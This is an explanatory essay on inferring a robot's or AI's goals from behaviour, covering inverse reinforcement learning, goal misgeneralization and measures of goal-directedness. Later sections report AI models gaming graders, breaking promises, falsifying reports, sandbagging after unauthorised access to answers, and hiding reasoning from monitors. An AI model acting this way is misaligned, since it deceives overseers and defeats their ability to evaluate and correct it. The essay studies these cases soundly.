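So far, we have assumed that the robot knows what cupboards do. Baker and colleagues make the same assumption. In their mazes the agent can see everything, and they leave false beliefs for later work.

Now suppose the robot believes that the cupboard washes dishes. A robot could easily pick up this belief. If every kitchen it trained in had a dishwasher behind the left-hand door, it might have learned that plates put there come out clean. In a kitchen with a cupboard there instead, it would expect the cupboard to achieve "clear and washed" at a cost of 3. The cupboard would be worth 7 to it and the dishwasher 5, the same values as for a robot that wants only an empty table.

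| Explanation | Goal | Belief about the cupboard | β | Chance of cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different goal | Clear only | Stores plates | 1 | 0.88 |
| False belief | Clear and washed | Washes plates | 1 | 0.88 |
| Poor choices | Clear and washed | Stores plates | 0.1 | 0.31 |

The robot's act is equally likely under the first two rows. If we were sure the robot had the false belief, the probability that its goal was "clear only" would stay at the prior of 0.1 after we saw it use the cupboard. If we thought beforehand that a robot aiming for clean plates had a 5% chance of holding this belief, the probability of "clear only" would be about 0.69 instead of 0.997. Seeing the same behaviour on more evenings would not help us tell the two explanations apart, because a robot with a lasting false belief uses the cupboard as often as one with a different goal.

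Behaviour depends on the goal, the beliefs and the competence, so we can usually revise our account of one and still explain the same behaviour by adjusting another. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, illustrate this with a poker player called Alice. She has a full house, which only one possible hand could beat, and her opponent, Bob, is playing so confidently that he might have it. Alice bets that her hand is better. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. These goals are opposites in this hand, but each leads to the same bet when combined with the belief that goes with it.

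Language models raise the same problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss models that contradict in one conversation what they said in another. Such a contradiction doesn't prove that the model lied, because the text before a question can apparently change what a model believes, so it may be answering honestly both times. They argue that a language model's beliefs and goals are hard to establish at best, and that there may not always be a definite answer about what they are.

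Limited competence also makes it harder to infer a goal from behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model moved through small grids towards a goal square. It always succeeded on grids where it needed a key to open a door on the way. When the door was gone and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. It may have had a desire for keys, wrongly believed that it would need this one, or been bad at ignoring distractions. It also did worse on larger and more cluttered grids, where the goal was the same but the task was harder. Arghal and colleagues warn that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the absence of a goal.

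### Many reward functions fit one policy

These ties can remain even when we know what the robot would do in every possible situation, we understand its environment completely, and it always does what is best for its goal. Inferring the goal then means finding a reward function that explains the robot's policy, a problem known as *inverse reinforcement learning*.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions fit a given policy under these conditions. The test is that no other action may lead to a better future than the one the robot takes. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives it for rewards that depend only on the state. For every state *s* and every alternative action *a*,

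Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, robot's action) V(*s*′) ≥ Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) V(*s*′)

Here *s*′ is a possible next state, and V(*s*′) is the robot's expected total reward from that state on, with later rewards counting for less.

A reward function that gives 0 everywhere always passes this test. V is then 0 in every state, so both sides are 0 and every policy is optimal. Putting the plates in the cupboard would be optimal, and so would throwing them out of the window. Many less trivial reward functions pass too. They might reward the robot for an empty table, a full cupboard, saving water or leaving the dishwasher shut.

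Some of this variety is harmless, since doubling every reward, for instance, doesn't change which outcomes the robot prefers. To choose among the remaining reward functions, Ng and Russell suggest picking the one that makes the observed policy better than its rivals by the widest margin. This rules out a reward of 0 everywhere and is quick to compute. But the robot's designers may have used a different reward function that also fits the observed policy.

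Others have found conditions under which behaviour gives more away. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, confirm that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward. They offer a way round this for agents that also benefit from keeping their choices varied, and such agents choose in proportion to exp(β × value), like those in inverse planning. We can see why this helps from the dishes. A robot that always takes the best action shows only that it prefers the cupboard. A robot that uses the cupboard 88% of the time shows by how much, because

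ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2 = β × (value of cupboard − value of dishwasher)

If we know that β is 1, the cupboard must be worth 2 more to the robot. Without knowing β, we can't tell whether the robot strongly wants the cupboard or is choosing carefully.

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh proved in 2016 that watching an optimal agent in enough different environments would also remove most of the uncertainty about its goal. Arghal and colleagues doubt that language-model agents meet the conditions of the proof, which include behaving optimally and generalising perfectly to new environments.

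### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

A robot that puts greasy plates away may well not pursue its goal optimally, so we have to infer both its goal and how it plans. Armstrong and Mindermann studied this problem in humans, hoping that machines could learn people's preferences by watching them, but their main results apply to any agent.

"Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" splits an agent into a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, and it includes any biases and mistakes. The pair fits the agent if *p*(*R*) is the policy the agent follows. The paper's first theorem is that any reward function can fit any policy. This is because, for any policy, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward, and that planner can be combined with any reward function.

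The usual response to having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. They then show that some very strange explanations of any policy are nearly as short as an explanation can be. Here they are for the robot:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follows the robot's actual policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
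| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the robot actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the robot actually does, 0 for anything else |

Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the robot's policy. Building any row of this table from that policy takes only a few more lines of code. So none of the three rows can be much longer than the shortest explanation that fits.

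They also show that every explanation of a robot's behavior has an opposite of about the same length. Suppose a robot wants clean plates and plans well. If we reverse both its reward, so that it wants dirty plates, and its planner, so that it does whatever is worst for its goal, the new robot does exactly what the old one did. Its description is longer only by the code for two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to determine which of the two robots we have.

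These results assume a programming language in which such small changes take little code, since a language built for the purpose could make any explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation we would consider reasonable is *more* complicated than the strange ones, citing how intricate human biases are and how much people disagree about what is rational. That argument is weaker for robots, because an engineer may have written the planner. In that case we can look it up, and far fewer reward functions fit once we know the planner. Simplicity worked in Baker and colleagues' experiment on detours because they held the planner fixed and compared only goals.

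The first row of the table is more plausible than it looks, because it describes an agent that acts out of habit. Smith and colleagues discuss a language model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language. It might have been planning to deceive the monitor, or it might just have picked up a habit of writing that way. Smith and colleagues think habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but they say they would need to investigate further to tell.

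People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share what they call *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that we could not have learned these from observation alone. The expectation of efficient action that Gergely and colleagues found in 12-month-olds seems to be one of them. It generally works for people, but we have less reason to trust it for a machine that learned in a very different way.

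Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that we could look inside the agent. If Alice were a program, we could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But we would need to be sure that a variable called "cards" really stands for the cards.

If two explanations attribute different goals to a robot but agree about what it would do in every situation, either can be used to predict it. The choice between them still matters for judging failure, because the robot failed at its own goal under one explanation and succeeded under the other. Philosophers disagree about whether there is any fact about which goal the robot had in such a case.

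### Knowing the goal but not the beliefs

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what it will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) make three assumptions that favour the observer. The agent always does what it believes is best. The observer can see how highly the agent values each outcome. The agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in its training environment, a condition they call *grounding*.

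In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, to make patients healthy. In the training data, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. Treatment B works for all of these patients, and A works for half. For everyone else, each treatment works a third of the time. The system then moves to a clinic where every patient takes a second drug that sets their blood pressure to that level.

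The system might not choose B now, even though it seems obvious that it will. In training, 60% of the patients had a different blood pressure, and nobody has seen how such patients respond once a drug has changed it. The system might believe that B would now work for 80% of all patients and A for 20%, or it might equally believe that B would work for 40% and A for 80%. Both sets of beliefs are consistent with everything that happened in training.

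We can rule out a choice only if its highest possible success rate is below its rival's lowest. In the worst case, B works only for the 40% of patients in whom we have seen it succeed. In the best case, A works for the 20% in whom we have seen it succeed and for all of the unseen 60%, or 80% in total. So we can't rule out A. If 90% of the training patients had had the right blood pressure, B's worst case would be 90% and A's best case would be 45% + 10% = 55%, so we could be certain that the system would choose B.

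Bellot and colleagues then relax their assumptions. The table gives limits on how far ahead each treatment could be by the system's own estimate, where 1 is the largest possible lead.

| What the observer assumes | Largest possible lead for A | Largest possible lead for B |
|---|---|---|
| The system's beliefs about the training data are exact | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Those beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
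| When a patient counts as healthy, the system's own goal agrees at least 90% of the time | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Nothing about how the system's goal relates to health | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, we learn nothing from watching the system. We also learn less when the system is imperfectly competent. If it can't tell apart two options that differ by less than some amount, we can rule out an option only when it is worse by more than that amount.

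The robot that learned about left-hand doors is in a similar position to the medical system. The belief about left-hand doors was correct in every kitchen it trained in, and so was the belief that only the machine behind the door washes plates. We could not tell from what it did there which of the two it had learned. Training in more varied kitchens would have narrowed this down, and Bellot and colleagues prove that an agent with correct beliefs about several environments is easier to predict.

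But their limits describe the worst case, because they count every belief that fits the data, even peculiar ones. An observer who treats some beliefs as more likely than others can still make a sensible guess, as we did when we gave the false belief about the cupboard a 5% chance. How reliable the guess is depends on how accurate that figure is.

### Modelling plans that go wrong

The number β covers all random errors but no others, while Armstrong and Mindermann's planners can make any error. Modeling the particular ways planning tends to go wrong may be more useful.

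Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) did this in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. Their agents plan a limited distance ahead, carry out that partial plan, and then plan again. In one puzzle, an agent has to collect keys and open doors to reach a gem. It uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, then gets stuck because it should have collected two more keys first. The agent never gets a gem, but the method, like Meltzoff's 18-month-olds, still infers the goal from the failed attempt. It correctly identifies which gem the agent was trying to reach, because spending the key that way is a natural mistake for a short-sighted planner with that goal.

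For the dishes, we can similarly suppose that a robot that wants clean plates plans well (β = 1) but forgets about washing on 5% of evenings, and then acts as if it only had to clear the table. Its chance of using the cupboard on a given evening is about 0.05 × 0.88, or 0.044. After we see the robot use the cupboard once, "clear only" has a probability of 0.69, the same as when we allowed a 5% chance of a false belief. If the robot uses the cupboard again on the second evening, forgetting becomes much less plausible and "clear only" rises to 0.98, provided that each lapse is independent of the last. If the alternative is a lasting false belief, "clear only" stays at 0.69.

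Armstrong and Mindermann could fairly reply that this builds in a normative assumption about which mistakes a robot is likely to make. If that assumption is wrong, so is the inference. A robot's lapses might cluster, perhaps because its memory fails whenever the kitchen is busy. It could then use the cupboard on two evenings in a row even though its goal on both was clean plates. But engineers can measure how far ahead the robot's planner searches and how often it loses track of a step in other chores, and replace the intuitive 5% with those figures.

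## Testing rival accounts of the robot's goal

A robot that puts greasy plates in the cupboard every evening may be trying only to clear the table, or it may be trying to clean the plates and believe that the cupboard washes them. We can't tell which by watching it for more evenings. We have to change the situation so that the two explanations predict different actions.

### The procedure

1. List the possible explanations of the robot's behaviour, each with a goal and the beliefs and competence that go with it.
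2. Find a situation in which the explanations predict different acts.
3. Check that the robot is able to perform each of those acts.
4. Put the robot in that situation and observe it.

Placing an open dishwasher beside the table would fail the second step. Using it would take less effort than walking to the cupboard, so a robot whose only goal was an empty table would use it too.

A better test is to tell the robot that the cupboard does not wash dishes. If its goal was clean plates and it falsely believed the cupboard would wash them, it should switch to the dishwasher. If its goal was only an empty table, it has no reason to switch. The table of scores uses the same values as before, with 10 points for reaching the goal, minus 3 for using the cupboard or 5 for using the dishwasher.

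| Explanation | Chance of cupboard before we tell it | Chance of cupboard afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wants only an empty table (β = 1) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Wants clean plates, has a false belief (β = 1) | 0.88 | 0.0003 |
| Wants clean plates, chooses poorly (β = 0.1) | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Ignoring poor choices for now, and allowing a 5% chance of the false belief, we found a 0.69 probability that the robot wanted only an empty table. If it uses the cupboard again after we tell it, this probability rises above 0.999. If it uses the dishwasher, the probability falls to 0.21, and to 0.03 if it uses the dishwasher again the next evening. One evening isn't enough because a robot that wants only an empty table still uses the dishwasher about 12% of the time.

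These figures assume that the robot believed us. If there is a 20% chance that a robot with the false belief ignored what we said, seeing it use the cupboard again raises the probability only to 0.92.

Telling the robot that a cupboard can't wash plates also hints that its owner wants them washed, since people don't usually mention this otherwise. A robot that was trying to please its owner, and had thought an empty table would be enough, might then switch to the dishwasher too. We can avoid this by saying nothing and letting the robot see a plate come out of the cupboard still greasy.

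The robot may also have no goal and be acting out of habit. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, habit is the more likely explanation. We could test the robot in a similar way by locking the cupboard. A robot that wants an empty table should put the plates somewhere else, while one acting out of habit may keep pulling at the door.

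The third step matters because a robot that can't open the dishwasher will use the cupboard whatever it wants.

### Moving the coin

The best-known test of this kind used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so an agent whose goal was the coin would have earned the same reward as one whose goal was the end of the level.

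Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still navigated the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

This rules out a general inability to play the game, but it does not entirely rule out an inability to recognise a coin that isn't next to a wall, a possibility Langosco and colleagues mention. The agent was not completely indifferent to the coin, though, because it missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

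The agent's goal of "reaching the end" could also have been either to get to the wall or just to move right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

They also found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and reported that an agent could learn to find coins anywhere in a level even if the training coins were all in the rightmost fifth. A few greasy plates in training might likewise be enough to teach a robot the difference between clearing and washing. But we can't rely on this, because another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had to find cheese in a maze, kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese had appeared over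 quite a large area in training.

A test can also show what an agent learned without showing that it learned the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This was a mistake only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, and the reward did not specify which.

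To distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of ability, Langosco and colleagues compared two models of an agent's path through a small grid. In one, the agent was heading for some square. In the other, it was following a fixed rule with no goal. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that an agent was pursuing a goal when it went to where its goal used to be, but only 0.07 when it had memorised a route and got stuck after starting from a new place. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, such as a kitchen.

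### How much an experimenter can learn

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much we could learn about a robot's reward function if we could put the robot in any situation we liked, assuming that it always does what is best for its goal.

Some uncertainty would remain, because rescaling all the rewards changes nothing and a reward of 0 everywhere fits any behaviour. But we can reduce all other uncertainty as much as we want.

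In this method, the experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states to find the ones it values most and least. The experimenter then offers it a choice between each remaining state and a gamble that yields either the best or the worst state.

Suppose the first stage shows that our robot most wants clean plates in the cupboard and least wants broken plates. We assign these outcomes values of 1 and 0. We then let it choose between dirty plates in the cupboard for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of clean plates and a 50% chance of broken ones. If it takes the dirty plates, they are worth at least 0.5 to it, and we raise the chance of clean plates to 75%. If it then takes the gamble, dirty plates are worth between 0.5 and 0.75. Each choice halves the range, so seven choices narrow it to less than 0.01. A robot that wants only an empty table values dirty plates in the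 cupboard as highly as clean ones, so it would refuse every gamble that might break them.

The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, because the experimenter can test many states at once. But nobody can set up a kitchen in which plates come out clean or broken with a chosen probability, so Amin and Singh also considered experimenters with less power.

In one example, the experimenter can only add walls to a maze. The agent always takes the shortest route to a square, *x*. It may want only *x*, or it may also like another square, *y*, on the way. By adding walls, the experimenter learns that it does like *y*, and that it will settle for *y* if *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is no more than 4. We could similarly move the dishwasher further away each evening until the robot gives up and uses the cupboard. From that distance, we could learn how much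 it values clean plates compared with the effort of carrying them.

Amin and Singh tested this approach with simulated agents in mazes of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 points to the agent, five were worth 1 each, and the rest were worth nothing. Methods that used a single maze typically got the value of at least one square wrong by more than 5 points, even with the best choice of maze and settings.

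Inferring a robot's goal from its behavior relies heavily on the assumption that the robot always chooses the best action for that goal. If it has false beliefs or plans badly, its choices may not reflect what it values. More experiments also can't separate Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs of opposites, such as a robot that maximizes a reward and one that minimizes the negative of that reward, because both act alike in every situation.

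### Ability and the use of ability

We could check whether the robot is able to wash plates by telling it to put one in the dishwasher. If it succeeds, we still need to know how much of this ability it uses when someone asks it to clear the table. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, proposed a way to measure this. They define *goal-directedness* as an agent's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal:

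goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-ability score − random score)

The random score is what the agent would get by choosing actions at random, and the full-ability score is what it would get by using its abilities fully. A result of 1 means the agent used its abilities fully, even if those abilities are poor.

Suppose our robot gets eight plates out of ten clean and into the cupboard when someone spells out every step, but only two out of ten when asked to clear the table. A robot acting at random gets none. Our robot's goal-directedness towards clean plates is therefore 2/8, or 0.25. Lack of ability explains only two of its eight failures when asked to clear the table. If it removes all ten plates from the table whenever it can, its goal-directedness towards an empty table is 1.

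Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement was slightly off. They separately asked each model only to estimate a block's height, recorded its errors, and simulated the towers it would have built if its estimates were that accurate.

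Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell far short of what it could do.

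These models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful for separating inability from other explanations, as long as the agent understands how the smaller tasks fit together. A robot that can load a dishwasher might not realise that loading it is part of clearing a table, and its low score would then reflect poor planning.

We also can't tell from a low score what the agent was aiming for instead. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which would discourage repeated measurements. Similarly, a robot might have clean plates as a goal but give priority to saving time.

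### Breaking a tie

Weak preferences are easiest to see when acting on them requires no extra steps. Arghal and colleagues tested a language model in small grids, where it picked up a useless key in 17% of runs. They also built grids with two equally short paths to the goal square and a useless key on one path. If the model's only goal were to reach the square, it would have no reason to prefer either path, but it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

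Arghal and colleagues also tested the model on the same grids without the key. Its routes with and without the key overlapped by only about 66% on average, which suggests that the key affected its choice of route. Some of the difference may be chance, though, because the model doesn't always take the same route twice. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the instruction to reach the goal.

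We can make the two options take equal effort by putting the cupboard and the dishwasher equally close to the table. The earlier robot, which valued clean plates at only 1 extra point and used the cupboard 73% of the time to save effort, would then use the dishwasher 73% of the time. A robot that didn't care about clean plates at all would use each about half the time.

Arghal and colleagues also checked whether the model was relying on features of the grid that were irrelevant to the task. They reflected the grids, rotated them, and swapped the start with the goal, and found no significant change in performance. This makes it unlikely that the model had learned something like "go to the top right", as the agent in the cheese maze had. We could run the same check on our robot by swapping the cupboard and the dishwasher.

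### Grader or user

Developers often train language models with a *grader*, a program that scores the models' work. If the grader rewards what users want, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves exactly like one that aims to help users. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these aims by changing what models believed. In that experiment, OpenAI's o3 favoured its grader.

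The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, that described what different parties preferred. The documents never described a model acting on these preferences, so a model could not just copy the behaviour. The researchers did not state the grader's preferences in the instructions, because a model might recognise this as a test and do what it thought the testers wanted.

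The first attempts to test rival accounts of a model's goal failed because they changed the model's beliefs about only one party at a time. One model had learned to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European law required a certain coding style, it reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns what a grader wants may conclude that users want the same thing, and do it for the users' sake.

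Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of each model and gave them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader preferred style A and users preferred style B, and the other learned the reverse. They then measured how often each copy used style A:

gap = rate of A when the grader prefers A − rate of A when users prefer A

The gap is positive when the model follows the grader and negative when it follows users. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so a model had little other reason to prefer one.

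Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to favor the grader slightly. The researchers think this model's training had not fully worked, but the result could also mean that the method is sometimes wrong.

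They then tested versions of o3 saved at different points in its training, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either break the promise or leave the work unfinished. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
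|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Anyone who saw only those runs would probably have thought it was trying to be honest. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify reports.

This is strong evidence that the late version's behaviour depended on what it thought the grader wanted, but it does not show why. The model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding further training. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both possibilities. The documents may also have changed more than the beliefs they were meant to change. The early version broke its promise much less often after reading either set, perhaps because both discussed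 honesty so much. The trend also comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks.

Engineers could run the same experiment on a robot with a language-model planner. They would teach one copy that the scoring program rewards an empty table and that owners want clean plates. They would teach the other that the program rewards clean plates and that owners want an empty table. If the first copy puts the plates in the cupboard and the second puts them in the dishwasher, the planner is following the score.

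### Looking inside

An engineer can read a robot's goals if a person wrote them. A neural network has no written list of goals, but researchers can try to decode what it represents. They usually train a *probe*, a small program that learns to predict some fact from the network's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it runs.

Arghal and colleagues used probes to reconstruct their model's picture of the grid. The best probe correctly identified about 75% of the squares, and the reconstruction usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their actual positions.

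This helps to separate false beliefs from different goals. If a model makes a wrong move that would have been right in the grid it seems to represent, it may have had the right goal but a false belief about the grid. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right in the grid it seemed to represent. Some of these matches must be luck, because there are only four possible moves. The decoded grid also predicted the model's moves overall slightly less well than the real grid did, so the probe was not capturing everything the model used.

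Arghal and colleagues could also decode part of the model's plan. Just before the model acted, a probe correctly predicted its next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Longer plans were harder to decode. The most accurate probe got all of the next five moves right only 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

But information can be present in a network without affecting what it does. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. Changing a single layer had no effect on the model's moves, and only changing all the layers at once did. They also used their probes to look for a goal they had given the model themselves. Finding a goal that nobody knows about would be harder.

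Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that such attempts can succeed. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. They then used probes to predict which task a network had learned from its weights, the numbers fixed by training. The probes did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can achieve the same goal.

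I think this result shows less than Rajcic and Søgaard claim. We could probably find out which task a network had learned by giving it points from both tasks and seeing which ones it sorted correctly. If so, the weights contain the answer, and the probes failed to extract it. They themselves accept that the probes may be at fault.

The result is also weak evidence about decoding activations. The experiment's probes had to detect a pattern that held across hundreds of separately trained networks, while Arghal and colleagues studied a single network as it worked. It is also doubtful whether a program that sorts points has a goal in the sense that matters for a robot. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to expect a robot's weights to contain an easily readable label such as "empty table".

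Even if researchers succeed in reading a goal from inside a system, they may have read it from a part that doesn't choose the system's actions. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose its moves and another, used in training, that estimated how much reward was coming. The second component gave its highest estimates when the agent was next to the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. Someone who looked only at those estimates would have expected the agent to stop at the wall, but it never stopped there.

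### Asking for reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which can reveal things that would be hard to learn from their behaviour. Højmark and colleagues mention a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos that gained unauthorised access to the answers to a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". We might have concluded from the score alone that it wasn't very good at the task.

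But models don't always mention what influences them. In tests of whether a model was pursuing its grader's approval, the two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30–32% of runs and acted to please it in 39–42%. So in some runs, they acted to please the grader without mentioning it.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less complete. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 reasoned about graders without writing it down, and did so more as training went on. When researchers steered the model's activations away from representing the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so its written reasoning had left out something that affected what it did.

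Written reasoning can still be informative. *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Google's safety report for the language model, says that the model's reasoning is readable by default, and that the model can often hide its intentions from a monitor when it has a reason to, but then does worse on hard tasks. Mowshowitz quotes the model deciding against a hack because it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". If that was its real reason, we would want to know whether it acts differently when it thinks nobody will find out.

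A robot's own account is most useful in the first step of the procedure, where it can suggest explanations we hadn't thought of. Suppose we ask our robot why it put the plates in the cupboard, and it says it thought the cupboard would wash them. If 90% of robots with that false belief would say this, and 30% of robots that want only an empty table would too, the probability that ours wants only an empty table falls from 0.69 to about 0.43. If training has taught all of them to give the same excuse, the probability stays at 0.69. In either case, we can show the robot a greasy plate coming out of the cupboard and see where it puts the next one.

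## Whether there is a fact about which goal a robot has

Even after we have run every test we can think of, two accounts of a robot's goal may still fit everything it did. There may be a fact about which account is right that our tests can't reveal, or there may be no such fact. An agent can fail only at a goal it has, so if there is no fact about which goal the robot had, there is no fact about whether it failed by its own standard. Philosophers have looked for what determines a robot's goal in its pattern of behaviour, its inner states, its training, and the people who built it.

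### Goals as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We take the *physical stance* when we apply the laws of physics to its parts. We take the *design stance* when we assume that it works as its makers intended, as we do when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. We take the *intentional stance* when we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this last way has beliefs and desires, whatever is inside it.

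We gain little by saying that a thermostat wants the room to be warm, because we can predict what the thermostat will do just as well by knowing that it is a switch. But if a household robot washes plates in the sink when the dishwasher is broken, and waits when someone else is using the sink, the goal of clean plates explains many movements that have little else in common.

Dennett also argues, in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), that whether a machine makes an error depends on what it is for. He imagines an American drinks machine that detects quarters. A Panamanian quarter-balboa puts the machine into the same internal state as a quarter, so the machine accepts it. This is an error, because the machine is there to collect quarters. If someone then ships the machine to Panama to collect quarter-balboas, accepting the Panamanian coin becomes correct and accepting an American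 quarter becomes an error, although nobody has changed the mechanism.

A catering firm could similarly buy our robot to keep dirty plates in a cupboard until a van collects them. The robot would make the same movements as in the owner's kitchen, and they would be correct.

One worry is that this makes goals a convenience for the observer. Someone who knew the position of every atom in the robot could predict its movements without mentioning goals, so perhaps it doesn't really have any. Dennett replied by comparing beliefs to centres of gravity. We would not find a chair's centre of gravity by taking the chair apart, but it has a definite location, and anyone who gets it wrong will be surprised when the chair tips over. Someone who tracked only the atoms would also miss that loading a dishwasher and scrubbing at a sink are both ways to clean dishes.

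On this view, the robot's goal is whichever one best predicts what it does across a wide range of situations. If it keeps using the cupboard after seeing greasy plates come out, the goal that best predicts this is an empty table, so it succeeded. If two goals predict equally well in every situation, Dennett would say there is no further fact about which one it has.

### Putting a number on it

Matt MacDermott and colleagues turned a similar idea into a measure in "Measuring Goal-Directedness" (2024). As Rajcic and Søgaard report it, an agent is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its choices by supposing it is optimising for that outcome. The standard example is a mouse in a maze that may or may not want cheese. A mouse that turns at random gets the lowest score, and one that always makes the single best move gets the highest.

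We can do a simplified version of the calculation for the dishes. Suppose the robot uses the cupboard on 88% of evenings and the dishwasher on the rest. For each possible goal, we choose the value of β, the robot's reliability in picking the best action, that gives the best predictions. We don't let β go below 0. We then compare those predictions with a coin toss:

score = average of log₂(probability we gave to what the robot did) − log₂(0.5)

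A score of 0 means that the goal was no help in predicting the robot, and 1 means that it predicted every choice perfectly.

| Goal | Belief about the cupboard | Best β | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | Stores plates | 1 | 0.47 |
| Clear and washed | Stores plates | 0 | 0 |
| Clear and washed | Washes plates | 1 | 0.47 |

The score depends on the belief we assume as well as on the goal. In the last row, changing that belief raised the score for wanting clean plates from 0 to 0.47.

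### The maze without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard object that such measures go wrong in some simple cases. If there is no cheese in the maze, no route is better than any other, so every route is optimal, and a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one looking for cheese. Read literally, the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence.

MacDermott and colleagues answer that an agent always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect. But Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could earn in that maze, so all mice count as equally goal-directed. They also imagine a maze with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. They argue that whether the mouse counts as seeking the black hole depends on how we choose to model its options.

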